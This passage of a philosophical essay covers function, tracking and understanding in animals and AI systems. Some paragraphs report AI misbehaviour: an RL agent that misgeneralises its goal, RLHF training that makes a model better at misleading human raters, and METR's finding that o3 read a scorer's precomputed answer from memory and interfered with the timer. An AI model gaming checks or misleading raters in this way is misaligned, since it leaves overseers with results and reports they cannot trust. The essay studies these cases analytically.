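If Millikan is right, a rule can determine which correspondences count without anyone having chosen it. But much of James's point still holds. Low oxygen is the relevant condition because it kept earlier bacteria alive, and nothing inside the bacterium has to represent this fact. The rule also gives the ends of selection, which may not be the creature's own. Couples who use contraception defeat a biological function of sex without misunderstanding anything. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske placed more weight on individual learning. When an animal learns, an inner state that already indicates some condition gains control over a movement because it indicates that condition. The animal's own past then explains why the state has its present role.

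### Whether training supplies functions

A neural network is shaped by a history of correction during training rather than by natural selection. In the simplest form of training, each step changes every parameter *w* by −η × ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the error, ∂*L*/∂*w* is how fast the error rises as *w* increases, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Training therefore moves each parameter in the direction that reduces the error. So when part of a trained network helps with the task, it usually has its present form because earlier versions of it reduced the error, much as hearts have their present form because earlier hearts pumped blood.

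Natural selection works on a population whose members reproduce, and Millikan's main definition of proper function relies on things being copied from earlier ones, whereas training usually changes a single network and calculates which way to change it. Justin Garson (2017), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, argues that functions don't require reproduction. On his theory, some things in a population need only persist better than others because of what they do, as when the brain keeps some connections between neurons and loses others. Training fits this less neatly than the brain does, since it adjusts most parameters without discarding any, but it would be odd if this detail decided whether a network's states can be in error. For Dretske, the comparison with animal learning is closer still, because training gives an inner state control over an output when doing so has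 improved the result.

A harder problem is that training may not determine which function a state has. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which it had to run and jump to reach a coin, which was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the far right. We could say that the agent was supposed to reach the coin and failed, or that it was supposed to reach the far right and succeeded. Reaching either had earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward doesn't settle which description is right. Putting the coin elsewhere in a few of the training levels reduced the indeterminacy, and the agent then missed the coin less often.

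If training is to supply functions of its own, only differences that affected the reward can count. If the function was to get the coin only because the researchers wanted that, then it comes from the designers' intentions, as a thermostat's function does, and not from training.

Making proper function part of a functional criterion also raises a problem. Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact double of him. The double would behave just as Davidson did, but it would have no history of selection or learning, so on Millikan's theory its states would have no proper functions. Similarly, suppose a random number generator happened to produce the same parameters as a trained network. The two networks would give the same answers by the same steps, so no examination of their present workings could tell them apart, yet on this theory only the trained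 one could be in error. Some people accept this result, since such coincidences don't happen in practice. Others take it to show that history is merely good evidence of what a state is for.

### Text or the world

The function of language models is uncertain in the same way. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a language model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They were still passable predictions of text, since a date usually follows such a question. Whether the model performed its function depends on whether training adjusted it to text or to the world that text describes.

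The best-known argument that text alone is not enough for understanding comes from Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and the intentions speakers use them to communicate, which usually concern something outside language. To understand an expression is to work out the intention behind it. They argue that a system that has only seen expressions has no way to learn the intentions behind them.

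They illustrate this with two people, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it becomes good at predicting how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and starts replying in B's place. For a while A notices nothing, because much of the conversation is small talk. When A describes a catapult for throwing coconuts, the octopus can get away with some general praise. Then a bear attacks, and A asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has no idea what a bear or a stick is, so it can't work out a useful reply.

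This has not held up well as a prediction about behaviour. Language models were trained on far more than two people's messages, including a great deal of text about bears, and they can give sensible advice about them. But Bender and Koller's claim is about what a system can learn from text in principle. They would say that when the octopus sends helpful advice, A supplies the meaning by interpreting the message.

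Their opponents reply that text can contain evidence about meaning. Bender and Koller use the example of a system that learns Java from code alone, without seeing what the programs do when they run. But real code often contains tests, such as a line that checks that a function returns 4 when given 2, and Bender and Koller accept that such lines provide some information about meaning. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill and colleagues (2021) studied a learner that can find out whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. If each expression keeps the same value in all contexts, the learner can reproduce all the relations of sameness in meaning. For some languages in which values change with context, no algorithm can do this. Ordinary language is full of words whose values depend on context, such as "here" and "she", so the positive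 result doesn't apply to it directly.

Even a perfect record of the relations within text would not settle what some words refer to. Suppose there were a world that was an exact mirror image of ours, where people used "left" for what we call "right". They would write almost everything we write, including that most people are right-handed and that English runs from left to right. A system given only this text could learn everything about how "left" relates to other words without being able to identify which side it refers to. A single photograph labelled "the tree is on the left" could be enough to identify it. This suggests that text can convey much of the world's structure, but that a small amount of other evidence may be needed to connect that structure to particular things.

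Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, question whether this attachment has to be in the speaker's head. Most people who use the name "Peano" know little about the mathematician, and some of what they believe is false. They still refer to him, because their use of the name goes back through other speakers to him. A language model's words also have such a history, since the model got them from texts by people who were talking about things. Mandelkern and Linzen think this may be enough for reference. But it would not be enough for understanding, since a parrot that learned the name from a mathematician would also have this connection to Peano.

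Freeborn thinks the debate has confused two questions. He thinks researchers should first ask whether a language model has a systematic understanding of human language, and only then whether this gives it an understanding of the world. He argues that the two questions need different kinds of evidence and different rules for matching the model's inner states to what they represent. He sets language models aside and works on simpler cases in geometry, algebra and games.

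Suppose a model reads every announcement ever made at a railway station. It might learn that "delayed" implies a later arrival than the timetable gives, and that a cancelled train doesn't arrive at all. We can test its understanding of the language by asking which announcements contradict each other. To test its understanding of the railway, we would have to ask something that depends on the tracks, such as which trains will be late if a certain bridge closes. A model that does well on the first test could still do badly on the second.

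Freeborn's division clarifies what Bender and Koller dispute. Nobody denies that the octopus has learned many regularities of English. But Bender and Koller think knowing a language includes knowing how its expressions connect to things outside it, so they would not accept a yes to Freeborn's question about language while his question about the world was still open. People who think meaning lies mostly in the relations between words would accept that answer.

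### Training on human judgements

After a language model has learned to predict text, companies usually train it further on human judgements before releasing it. People choose the better of two answers, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to give answers that this network scores highly. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that this training can connect a model's inner states to the world.

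Coelho Mollo and Millière rely on the theory of proper functions, on which a state is about a condition in the world if it carries information about that condition and exists because carrying this information was useful. Suppose a model has read many texts about Australia that mention Sydney. It might be inclined to say that Sydney is the capital, but raters who know the capital will prefer "Canberra". Training then strengthens whatever inner states distinguish capitals from other big cities, because of a fact about Australia. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that such states can be about the world even if the model has never had a camera or a body. They also think that having a camera or a body wouldn't be enough, since a camera can supply information without giving any inner state the function of carrying it.

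One objection is that raters reward what seems true to them. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this by giving people a few minutes to judge a model's answers, both before and after training on human ratings. The training made the model no better at the tasks, but the rate at which people accepted its wrong answers rose by 24% for questions about a long passage and by 18% for programming problems. In these tasks, training seems to have selected for convincing answers.

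Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that selection doesn't have to reward truth every time. The nervous hare's alarm is about foxes because it was useful when there was a fox. Similarly, a model's states could be about capitals because some raters knew their geography. This seems a fair reply where raters can check the answers. Where they can't, a true answer and a merely convincing one get the same rating, as in the case of the coin at the end of the level. So there is probably no general answer to whether human ratings connect a model to the world. They may do so for capital cities but not for a long computer program that nobody has time to read.

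### Acting through tools

A language model can also act by writing a command, such as a search query or a few lines of code, in a format that another program recognises. That program carries out the command and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. Unlike the octopus, which could never find out whether its advice had worked, the model can then try something else if the result does not help with the task.

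When the result of a model's action only becomes part of its input, the model gets fresh information about the world. For example, if it runs a program that fails, the error message depends on what the program did, regardless of what people have written about similar programs. But the functions of the model's inner states still come from earlier training. When developers also use the results to update the model's parameters, success and failure can also shape what those states are for. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* suggests that models could keep learning this way from the situations their own actions produce, without ever larger collections of text.

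David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue for much more training of this kind. They object that human raters usually judge an answer before anyone has tried it, and they would prefer rewards that depend on consequences. For example, someone could follow a model's recipe and then report whether the cake tasted good. A person would still be judging, but they would judge the cake instead of the recipe.

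Some training already rewards results. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a model on problems whose answers a program could check. The reward depended mainly on whether the final answer was correct, and no person rated the reasoning. The model's score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%. In mathematics, a convincing wrong answer gets no reward as long as the answer key is right. Training there mostly rewards what is true rather than what seems true, but few subjects have an answer key.

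Models that act also support Dewey's point, because they change the environment that they and later models learn from. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a small language model on text from an encyclopedia, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. When they gave the models a passage about medieval churches to continue, the ninth model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Each model had adjusted to its training text, but that text had less and less to do with anything outside it. Other researchers have found that this collapse doesn't occur if developers keep the original text and add the new text to it.

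Feedback from actions can also adjust a model to the wrong part of the world. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gives an example. METR asked OpenAI's model o3 to make a program run faster. The model wrote code that searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring program had already calculated, and returned it. The code also interfered with the timer. The model had to be right about how the scoring program operated for this to work. As with the moth, the complaint is about which correspondence the model had, and it comes from people who wanted a faster program. METR also asked the model ten times whether the user had intended such behaviour, and it answered no each time.

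## What tracking is and the forms it takes

Moths, thermostats and language models all have inner states that depend on their surroundings, but those states allow them to do very different things. A system tracks a condition if one of its states depends reliably on that condition. This is a low standard, and the philosopher Kim Sterelny, chiefly in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), describes how some animals far exceed it. His distinctions, plus the weakest kind of dependence, give four forms of tracking: covariation, covariation used for control, robust tracking and decoupled representation.

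### From tree rings to beliefs

Two things covary if learning about one changes how likely the other is. In a dry region, for example, trees grow wide rings in wet years and narrow rings in dry ones. If half of all years are wet, but nine in ten years with wide rings are wet, then ring width covaries with rainfall. A scientist can use the rings to work out what the weather was like centuries ago, though the tree does nothing with the width of its old rings.

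Covariation is too common to reveal much about minds. In *The Evolution of Agency and Other Essays*, Sterelny (2001) describes a dispute over whether genes have a special role in carrying information about how an animal will develop. The temperature of crocodile eggs helps determine the sex of the young. Critics argue that if carrying information just means covarying, then the temperature of a nest carries the information that a crocodile is female, which they take to be absurd. Sterelny replies that information can also depend on biological function. A gene can have the function of producing a certain trait, while the temperature of a nest usually has no such function.

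Covariation with temperature helps explain why a thermostat works. Older models contain a strip of two metals that expand by different amounts, so the strip bends as the room cools, until it closes a switch and starts the furnace. If the strip bent at random, the room would not stay warm. Sterelny calls the biological equivalent a detection system. Spurrett, in *The Natural History of Desire*, describes such a system as mapping a cue directly to a response. A cockroach, for example, runs when it feels the gust of air from a toad's striking head.

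Ants are another example, which the blog post *Decoupled Representation* (2005) uses to illustrate a point from Millikan. Dead ants give off oleic acid, and an ant that detects it carries the corpse out of the nest. The same state in the ant both represents that a corpse is there and directs the ant to take it outside. When the biologist E. O. Wilson and his colleagues put oleic acid on live ants, other ants carried them out even though they were still moving.

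Tracking is robust when an animal tracks one condition through several cues, which makes it harder to fool. Cuckoos lay their eggs in the nests of reed warblers, and a warbler can use an egg's size, its colouring and the recent presence of a cuckoo to decide whether to reject it. Suppose each cue is right 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and the bird goes with the majority. It will then be right about 90% of the time, since 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896. If it loses one cue and guesses whenever the other two disagree, it will still be right 80% of the time. Using several cues gives less protection if they fail together, as size and colour might in poor light. The image classifier that relied on the background of a picture had no other cue to use when the background was misleading.

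Sterelny thinks that animals need more than simple detection mainly because of other organisms, some of which benefit from disguise. A cuckoo, for example, benefits if its egg looks like a warbler's. In his 2001 book, he objects to the claim that intelligent behaviour usually needs no inner model of the world. His reason is that the people who make this claim tend to choose examples in which an animal or robot deals with inanimate things, which don't disguise themselves.

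A warbler may recognise cuckoo eggs very reliably and still have only one use for this ability. A decoupled representation, by contrast, is not tied to a single response, and an animal can use it when the condition it represents is absent. In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let rats wander through a maze with no food at the end for ten days. When food appeared on the eleventh day, the rats needed only about a day to run the maze as well as rats that had found food there from the start. They had apparently learned the layout before they had any particular use for it.

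Beliefs are the usual example of decoupled representations. Sterelny describes true beliefs as a "fuel for success" because they help with many actions. Someone who believes that the river has frozen might skate on it, walk across it or cancel a fishing trip, depending on what they want. An animal whose beliefs are separate from its desires can also reason about means to an end, for instance that turning left would lead it to food.

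These forms do not strictly build on one another. As *Decoupled Representation* points out, Sterelny allows that a single cue could in principle produce a decoupled representation. He thinks this is unlikely to evolve, because single cues are fairly unreliable and a state that guides many actions does a lot of damage when it is wrong. He also writes that decoupled representation "is nothing but very broad-banded response", meaning that an animal has it when it can respond in very many ways. The blog post gives convincing counterexamples. One animal might choose among many responses using only what it senses at that moment, while another might consult a long memory to decide between just two.

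### When tracking pays

Even simple tracking is not always worthwhile, as in the example of the plant with a poor cue for dry years. More generally, suppose the world is in state A with probability *p* and otherwise in state B. An organism scores 1 if its act suits the state and 0 if it doesn't, and it has a cue that is right with probability *r* in either state. If it follows the cue, its average score is *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *r* = *r*. If it ignores the cue and always does what suits the more common state, its average score is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. So tracking is worthwhile only when *r* is larger than both *p* and 1 − *p*. If using the cue lowers the score by *c*, then *r* − *c* must be larger than both.

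The table shows the scores for a cue that is right 80% of the time.

| Probability of A | Best fixed act | Following a free cue | Following a cue that costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

An organism may do best to ignore a cue that is right four times in five if one state is much more common than the other. When *p* is 0.9, A occurs on 90 of every 100 occasions and B on 10. The cue correctly indicates B on 8 of those 10 occasions and wrongly indicates B on 18 of the 90. So even when the cue indicates B, A is more than twice as likely. Relying on the cue's accuracy alone commits the base-rate fallacy. Autzen (2017), in *Error management, reliability and cognitive evolution*, argues that Sterelny's account commits this fallacy, at least in its full generality, where a tracking state is tightly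 linked to one behaviour. Autzen thinks the account can work where the link is looser, given a suitable definition of reliability and a model of evolution in environments that vary by chance.

The calculation fits two conditions that Godfrey-Smith set for cognition to be useful, which Seth discusses in *Agent-Based Modelling and the Environmental Complexity Thesis*. The environment must vary in ways that matter to the organism, so *p* can't be too close to 0 or 1. These variations must also have a stable relation to what the organism can observe, so *r* has to be high.

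Real mistakes are rarely equally bad, however. Turner, Morgan and Griffiths (2024), in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, model a jellyfish that can either flee from predators or save energy by staying where it is. A jellyfish that ignores cues always flees. One that uses them does better if

*G* × (share of safe occasions on which it stays) − *L* × (share of predators it misses) > cost of the sensor.

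Here *G* is the average loss from fleeing on every safe occasion, and *L* is the average loss from missing every predator. If all the payoffs are 1 or 0 and the cue is equally accurate in both states, this reduces to *r* − *p* > cost, the same rule as before.

In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, a predator is present a quarter of the time. The jellyfish loses 40 units of fitness if it misses the predator and about 6.7 if it flees needlessly, so *L* is 10 and *G* is about 5. With a sensor that is right 80% of the time, the jellyfish gains 4 and loses 2, so tracking is worthwhile if the sensor itself reduces fitness by less than 2. With a sensor that is right 60% of the time, it gains 3 and loses 4, so always fleeing is better.

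But a jellyfish with the poor sensor could also flee at fainter touches. In the model, the strength of touches follows a bell curve, with a higher average when there is a predator. If the jellyfish sets its threshold low enough to miss only 5% of predators, it will stay put on about 13% of safe occasions. It then gains about 0.64 and loses 0.5, so it does slightly better than one that always flees, provided the sensor uses very few resources. Yet it now responds correctly on only a third of occasions, compared with 60% before. Like the hare that runs from every rustle, the jellyfish does better by making more mistakes, which is a problem for measuring adjustment by how often responses match conditions.

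Turner and colleagues define the complexity of an environment as *G* divided by *L*, which is highest when both mistakes matter equally. They find that complexity makes it easier for tracking to evolve, as the environmental complexity thesis suggests. Once tracking exists, however, a simpler environment can improve it. In one example, predators become deadlier, which lowers complexity from 0.86 to 0.43. Jellyfish whose sensors are already good then evolve better sensors, while those with poor sensors lose out to jellyfish that always flee.

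Sensors can use a lot of energy. Turner and colleagues mention that a blowfly's retina uses 8% of the fly's energy. An animal can justify devoting more energy to sensing if it uses the same state for several decisions. Suppose a cue improves each decision by 0.2, as it does in the table when *p* is 0.6, but sensing it takes energy equivalent to 0.3. The cue is not worth sensing for one decision, but it is for two, because the total benefit is then 0.4. Decoupled representation therefore has an advantage, though a mistaken state will now spoil both decisions.

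All these calculations assume that a sensor's accuracy doesn't depend on what other organisms do. Bedau (1996), in *The Extent to which Organisms Construct their Environments*, similarly criticises Godfrey-Smith's model of flexible behaviour, in which each organism faces a fixed environment alone. If most warblers succeed in rejecting cuckoo eggs by colour, the cuckoos whose eggs match the warblers' will leave the most young, and colour will become a worse cue, possibly too poor to be worth tracking.

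Even where tracking is useful, the behaviour it produces can have a simple source. Seth repeats Herbert Simon's example of an ant on a beach. The ant's path looks very complicated, although the ant only turns aside at each clump of sand. Selection can therefore favour complex behaviour without favouring complex inner states.

### Whether a detector represents anything

The philosopher William Ramsey thinks it is a mistake to say that the strip in a thermostat represents the temperature. He argues that we should call a state a representation only if it meets what he calls the job-description challenge. According to *Predictive processing and the representation wars*, this means that the state must do something we would ordinarily recognise as representing, and that treating it as a representation must help to explain how the system works.

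A state that merely responds to a condition seems to fail both requirements. Ramsey compares such states to the firing pin of a gun. The pin moves when someone pulls the trigger, and its movement makes the gun fire, but nobody thinks it represents the trigger being pulled. The strip likewise bends in the cold and closes a switch, and saying that it represents the cold doesn't help explain how it does this.

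Dretske would answer that the strip controls the furnace because it covaries with temperature, so what it indicates is part of the explanation. That is true, but the covariation explains why an engineer put the strip there. An engineer also chooses a firing pin because it moves reliably with the trigger. This kind of reliability makes a part useful in a chain of causes, but it isn't enough to make the part a representation.

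Maps look much more promising. On a good map, if one village is nearer to the church than another, its dot is nearer to the dot for the church. More generally, a structure-preserving map *f* pairs inner states with outer conditions so that a relation *R* holds between inner states *x* and *y* exactly when a relation *S* holds between *f*(*x*) and *f*(*y*). Ramsey accepts that something that works like a map can meet his challenge. We naturally say that a map represents the land, and the match between them helps explain why travellers arrive. A map can also be wrong in a particular place, for example by showing a bridge too far north.

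However, simple detectors have structure-preserving maps too. *Structural representations*, which defends the distinction between maps and detectors, discusses a challenge from the philosopher Alex Morgan that uses the same thermostat. The strip bends more at colder temperatures, so it is more bent at 15 degrees than at 18. "More bent" among the strip's possible shapes therefore corresponds to "colder" among the temperatures, and the definition requires only this correspondence.

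A defender could say that an ordinary thermostat doesn't use this order, since its furnace depends only on whether the switch is open or closed. But some heating systems use the whole range, running harder the colder it gets. It would be strange if replacing an ordinary thermostat with one of these systems turned a mere detector into something that represents temperature.

Maps are also very easy to find. Suppose four towns lie along a road and four cups on a shelf have different weights. If we pair the lightest cup with the first town, the next lightest with the second, and so on, the cups map the road. Only one of the 24 possible pairings preserves the order of the towns from first to last if the relation among the cups has to be "heavier than", but all 24 do if we may define any relation we like. The mathematician Max Newman raised this problem for Bertrand Russell's theory of perception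 in 1928. *Exploring the role of structuralist methodology in the neuroscience of consciousness* defends the use of structure in explaining experience but concedes that structural similarity is "a fairly unconstrained relation".

The obvious remedy is to count only maps that the system uses. *A tale of two densities* calls this "exploitable structural similarity", although it criticises one popular application of the idea. *Visual Perception and the Emergence of Minimal Representation* similarly holds that an inner structure has content if its role in dealing successfully with the environment depends on its accuracy. We can test for this by changing the map. Swapping two towns on the map a driver is reading will send her to the wrong one, whereas swapping two cups that she isn't using as a map won't affect her.

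Requiring that the covariation be used therefore excludes the cups and the tree rings but not the thermostat. If someone bends the thermostat's strip, the room will get too hot or too cold, and we can predict which from the way the strip was bent. So this requirement separates unused covariation from covariation used for control, but it doesn't separate control from anything more advanced.

Systems still differ in how much structure they use, but this is a difference of degree, so it doesn't give Ramsey the sharp distinction he wanted. A strip uses one order, from colder to warmer. A map of ten towns gives 45 distances between pairs of towns, and a traveller might need any of them.

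Requiring that a state be usable when the condition it tracks is absent does exclude the thermostat. The bend of its strip depends on the current temperature and can't stand in for tomorrow's temperature or another room's. A driver, by contrast, can plan a route at home with none of the towns in sight. *Between Ecological Psychology and Enactivism* suggests that brain activity that fills in for missing parts of a stimulus may meet Ramsey's challenge for a similar reason. Seeing a cup in front of us can still count as representing it, as long as we could also use the same state when the cup is gone.

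Requiring that a state stand in for something absent is still too weak, though. Many organisms have a circadian clock, a chemical cycle of about a day that keeps running in the dark. A plant with such a clock can prepare for sunrise during the night, so the clock stands in for the absent sun. But it may do so by starting the same few processes at the same hour every day, like the timer on a boiler. We can exclude such cases by also requiring that the system be able to use the state for various purposes, which leads back to Sterelny's decoupled representation. The distinction between representation and simpler tracking therefore depends mostly on use, absence and variety, rather than on the structure-preserving map that was supposed to provide it.

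### Counterfactual modelling as a boundary

Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020), in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, propose a stricter criterion. They argue that cognition begins when an organism can model what would happen under conditions that may not hold, and that flexible behaviour is not enough.

According to the free energy principle, a mathematical theory, organisms survive by staying in states that are probable for their kind. The "surprise" of a sensory state is the negative logarithm of its probability, so being on dry land is very surprising for a fish. An organism can't calculate surprise directly, because it doesn't know everything that affects its senses. On this theory, it instead reduces a related quantity, called free energy, which depends on its sensory states and on its own model of what causes them.

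Corcoran and colleagues consider a creature that meets Spencer's definition of life literally, adjusting its inner relations to outer ones but never acting. When food runs short, it keeps slowing its metabolism until it starves. The example is a little unfair to Spencer, whose stag runs away from the hunter, but it shows that inner adjustment without action does little to help a creature survive.

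They mainly compare three creatures that do act. The simplest resembles the bacterium *E. coli*. It swims straight while the food concentration rises and turns in a random direction when the concentration falls. This usually works, but the creature can't distinguish a real decline from a momentary dip, and it keeps no record of where it has been.

The next creature has a circadian clock and can follow how its inputs change over longer periods. Suppose the liquid around it thickens on cold nights, so that swimming takes more energy. At first it reacts as if it were in a bad place and turns more often. Gradually it associates the extra effort with the time of day and saves its most demanding activities for the warm hours. It then becomes active at its usual time even on an unusually cold morning. Relying on the time of day is often sensible, since most mornings are typical, but the creature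 would take a long time to readjust if someone moved it from a European winter to an Australian summer.

The most sophisticated creature can compare what different actions would lead to in different possible worlds. If sunlight dries up patches of food, it can consider a sunny world and a shady one and judge which is more like its own. It may then stay in the shade even though the food there is declining, because a random turn could take it somewhere worse. It can also act just to find out which world it is in. To choose well, it has to consider risk, which is how far the likely results differ from those it prefers, and ambiguity, which is how uncertain it would still be about what caused its observations.

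Corcoran and colleagues place the start of cognition between the creature with the clock and the one that compares possible worlds. The clock lets a creature act ahead of events, but the clock's states never become fully independent of what the creature senses, and they change only as fast as experience changes them. A creature that can model alternatives may respond well to a situation it has never met, if its model covers that situation. Because the two creatures differ in what they can do, there is some reason to mark the distinction, whatever we call it.

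Their account also undermines the idea that a closer fit means a better mind. They point out that organisms of very different complexity can be equally good models of the same environment. For example, if several chemicals are equally nourishing, the ability to tell them apart would only waste a bacterium's energy. A defender of the correspondence account could answer that intelligence depends on how widely a mind is adjusted as well as how closely, but then fit alone doesn't determine which minds are more intelligent.

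The proposal allows that bacteria could have cognition. Real *E. coli* are much more complex than the model creature, and they combine information from several senses. Corcoran and colleagues say that experiments showing *E. coli* seeking out information to plan their next search for food would be compelling evidence of cognition. But they would not call the behaviour cognition if simple learning could explain it. If they are wrong, they say they would accept a single scale on which cognition gradually gives way to simpler kinds of control, which is close to Spencer's view.

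Other philosophers require less for cognition. *Cognitive science meets the mark of the cognitive* contrasts the proposal with one from Matthew Sims and Julian Kiverstein (2021), who associate cognition with allostasis, the regulation of the body in anticipation of its needs. On their view, the creature with the clock would have a much better claim to cognition. Both sides rely on the free energy principle, so that principle evidently doesn't settle where cognition begins. The two sides could agree about everything each creature does and still disagree about which to call cognitive.

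Counterfactual modelling is also easier to achieve than the examples suggest. A short program for noughts and crosses can work through every possible sequence of moves and then choose the move with the best result. Almost all of the positions it considers never occur on the board. Corcoran and colleagues limit their proposal to biological systems, which excludes the program, but that restriction is unrelated to how it chooses its moves. If we judge only by function, the program does model alternatives, although only for one simple game whose rules a programmer supplied.

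## What understanding requires beyond tracking

The noughts and crosses program can model alternatives, but few people would say it understands much. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, have tried to say what understanding involves beyond having correct information. Much of what they describe consists of abilities, so their accounts can guide tests of a machine.

### What epistemologists mean by understanding

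*A theory of understanding for artificial intelligence* (Zhang, Aronowitz and Aspuru-Guzik, 2024) uses the example of a phone number to show that understanding seems to bring some ability beyond knowing. It is natural to say that Bob knows his phone number, but odd to say that he understands it. He might understand it if he could also work out how to dial it from abroad.

Jonathan Kvanvig holds that understanding requires, beyond tracking, a grasp of the explanatory and conceptual links between pieces of information. Grimm (2005) describes this further requirement as grasping what a difference depends on. For example, if one of two sealed tins bursts, someone who understands why can identify what was different about that tin. Grimm (2014), in *Understanding as knowledge of causes*, adds that we mainly grasp the causal relationship itself, or more broadly a fact about what could or must happen,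 rather than a true sentence about it.

Other philosophers put more weight on what people can do with an explanation. Alison Hills thinks that someone who understands why something is so can follow an explanation of it, give one in their own words and work out the explanation of a similar case. Henk de Regt thinks that scientists understand a theory when they can see its typical consequences without an exact calculation. If they picture a gas as moving molecules, they can see that heating it makes the molecules hit the container's walls harder, so the pressure rises. Catherine Elgin argues that understanding can rest on useful falsehoods. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that don't attract one another. No real molecules are like this, but the law helps people understand gases as long as they know where the falsehood makes little difference.

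Suppose a system predicts the pressure in a sealed tin. Each of these ideas suggests a way to test it.

| What the account requires | A test for the system |
|---|---|
| Grasping connections (Kvanvig) | Tell it that the tin holds half as much gas as it assumed, and check that all its related answers change to fit |
| Grasping what a difference depends on (Grimm) | Give it two tins that differ in pressure, temperature and colour, and ask which change would make the pressures equal |
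| Handling similar cases (Hills) | Ask it to explain why a tyre is harder after a long drive |
| Seeing consequences without calculation (de Regt) | Give it no figures, and ask what happens to the pressure if someone squashes the tin |
| Using a falsehood within its limits (Elgin) | Cool the gas until it is about to turn liquid, and see whether the system still relies on the ideal gas law |

A pressure gauge tracks the pressure in the tin very accurately but would fail every one of these tests, so passing them requires more than tracking. However, a language model might pass them by repeating what physics textbooks say about tins and tyres. An examiner can invent stranger cases, but it is hard to be sure that any case is new to a model trained on trillions of words. This is a good reason to look at how a system produces its answers.

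Epistemologists also disagree about whether understanding can be a matter of luck. Kvanvig imagines someone who has read about the history of the Comanche and can correctly answer every question about how the events were connected. He thinks this person understands the history even if the information is right only by accident, in which case the person doesn't have knowledge of it. Grimm (2006) argues in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?* that luck can spoil understanding just as it spoils knowledge. For the imaginary network whose parameters came from a random number generator, present workings could be enough for understanding on Kvanvig's view, while on Grimm's the lucky origin could count against it.

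### Freeborn's four conditions

Freeborn turns similar ideas into conditions on a system's inner workings. He says that an agent *S* systematically understands a property *p* of a target *T* insofar as it meets all of these:

- *S* contains a part, *M*, that works as an adequate model of some aspect of *T*.
- *M* tracks *p* systematically and has not just memorised it.
- Bridge principles connect the terms of *M* with those of *T*.
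- *S* can use *M* to derive facts about *p*, at least approximately.

His example is a physics student who wants to know how many nuclei remain in a radioactive sample of barium-137m. The student uses the equation d*N*/d*t* = −λ*N*, which means that the sample decays at a rate proportional to the number of nuclei left. Half of the remaining nuclei decay about every two and a half minutes, so a million become about 500,000 and then about 250,000. Real nuclei decay at random, but the model is adequate because it predicts the number closely enough for the student's purpose. It also works for times when nobody has taken a measurement, so the student hasn't just memorised a list.

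Bridge principles specify what the symbols stand for. Here *N* is the expected number of undecayed nuclei, *t* is the time on the laboratory clock, and λ comes from the known half-life. Without them, the same equation could describe a cup of coffee cooling. In a neural network, the bridge principles include the steps that turn a photograph into numbers and the rule that turns the network's output into an answer such as "cat". Freeborn counts them as part of the agent only if they are in place before anyone sees the results, run automatically, and contribute to what the agent can do. Otherwise, an observer who had seen the results could choose an interpretation that made almost any system right, as with the cups on a shelf that could stand for towns.

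The derivation condition has a similar purpose. If a scientist extracts information that a network contains but never uses, the scientist has derived it. In the barium example, the student does the calculation, so the student has the understanding.

These conditions are easier to meet than they look, since even the heating system that runs harder the colder it gets seems to meet them. Its metal strip bends with the temperature, including at temperatures it has never been exposed to. Its maker fixed which bend goes with which temperature, and the system itself turns the bend into an amount of heat. There seems little reason to treat it differently from a system that displays a number, even if an amount of heat isn't a claim about the temperature. Freeborn calls his account deliberately thin and allows understanding to come in degrees, so he could accept that the heating system understands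 one property of one room to a tiny degree. His conditions would then provide a scale rather than a boundary between tracking and understanding.

### Compression and stability

To exclude memorisation, Freeborn starts from the compression condition, L(*H*) + L(*D* | *H*) < L(*D*), which requires a hypothesis to shorten the description of the data. But he points out that a system can meet this condition by learning the wrong thing.

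Suppose 1,000 photographs each show a cow or a camel. Listing the correct labels takes 1,000 bits, one per photograph. Nearly all the cows are standing on grass and nearly all the camels on sand, so the rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" is wrong for only 20 photographs. If the rule takes 50 bits to state and each exception takes 10 bits to identify, the rule and its exceptions take 50 + 200 = 250 bits. The rule compresses the labels to a quarter of their length without using any feature of the animals. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut because it predicts well in the training data but fails when circumstances change.

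To catch shortcuts, Freeborn adds a stability test. Let ω be a situation and π a change to it that should make no difference to *p*. If *p̂*(*S*, ω) is the system's prediction in the original situation, then the test requires

*p̂*(*S*, ω) ≈ *p̂*(*S*, π(ω))

for every situation the system is meant to handle and every change of the chosen kind. In the example, an experimenter could move a cow onto sand. A system that relies on the ground will now call it a camel, so it fails.

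Freeborn offers stability only as a necessary condition. It isn't sufficient, because a system that outputs "cow" for every input is perfectly stable. We also have to make changes that should alter the answer, such as replacing the cow with a camel, and see whether they do. Together with changes that should leave the answer the same, these test whether a system responds to the right thing, which is close to Grimm's idea of grasping what a difference depends on.

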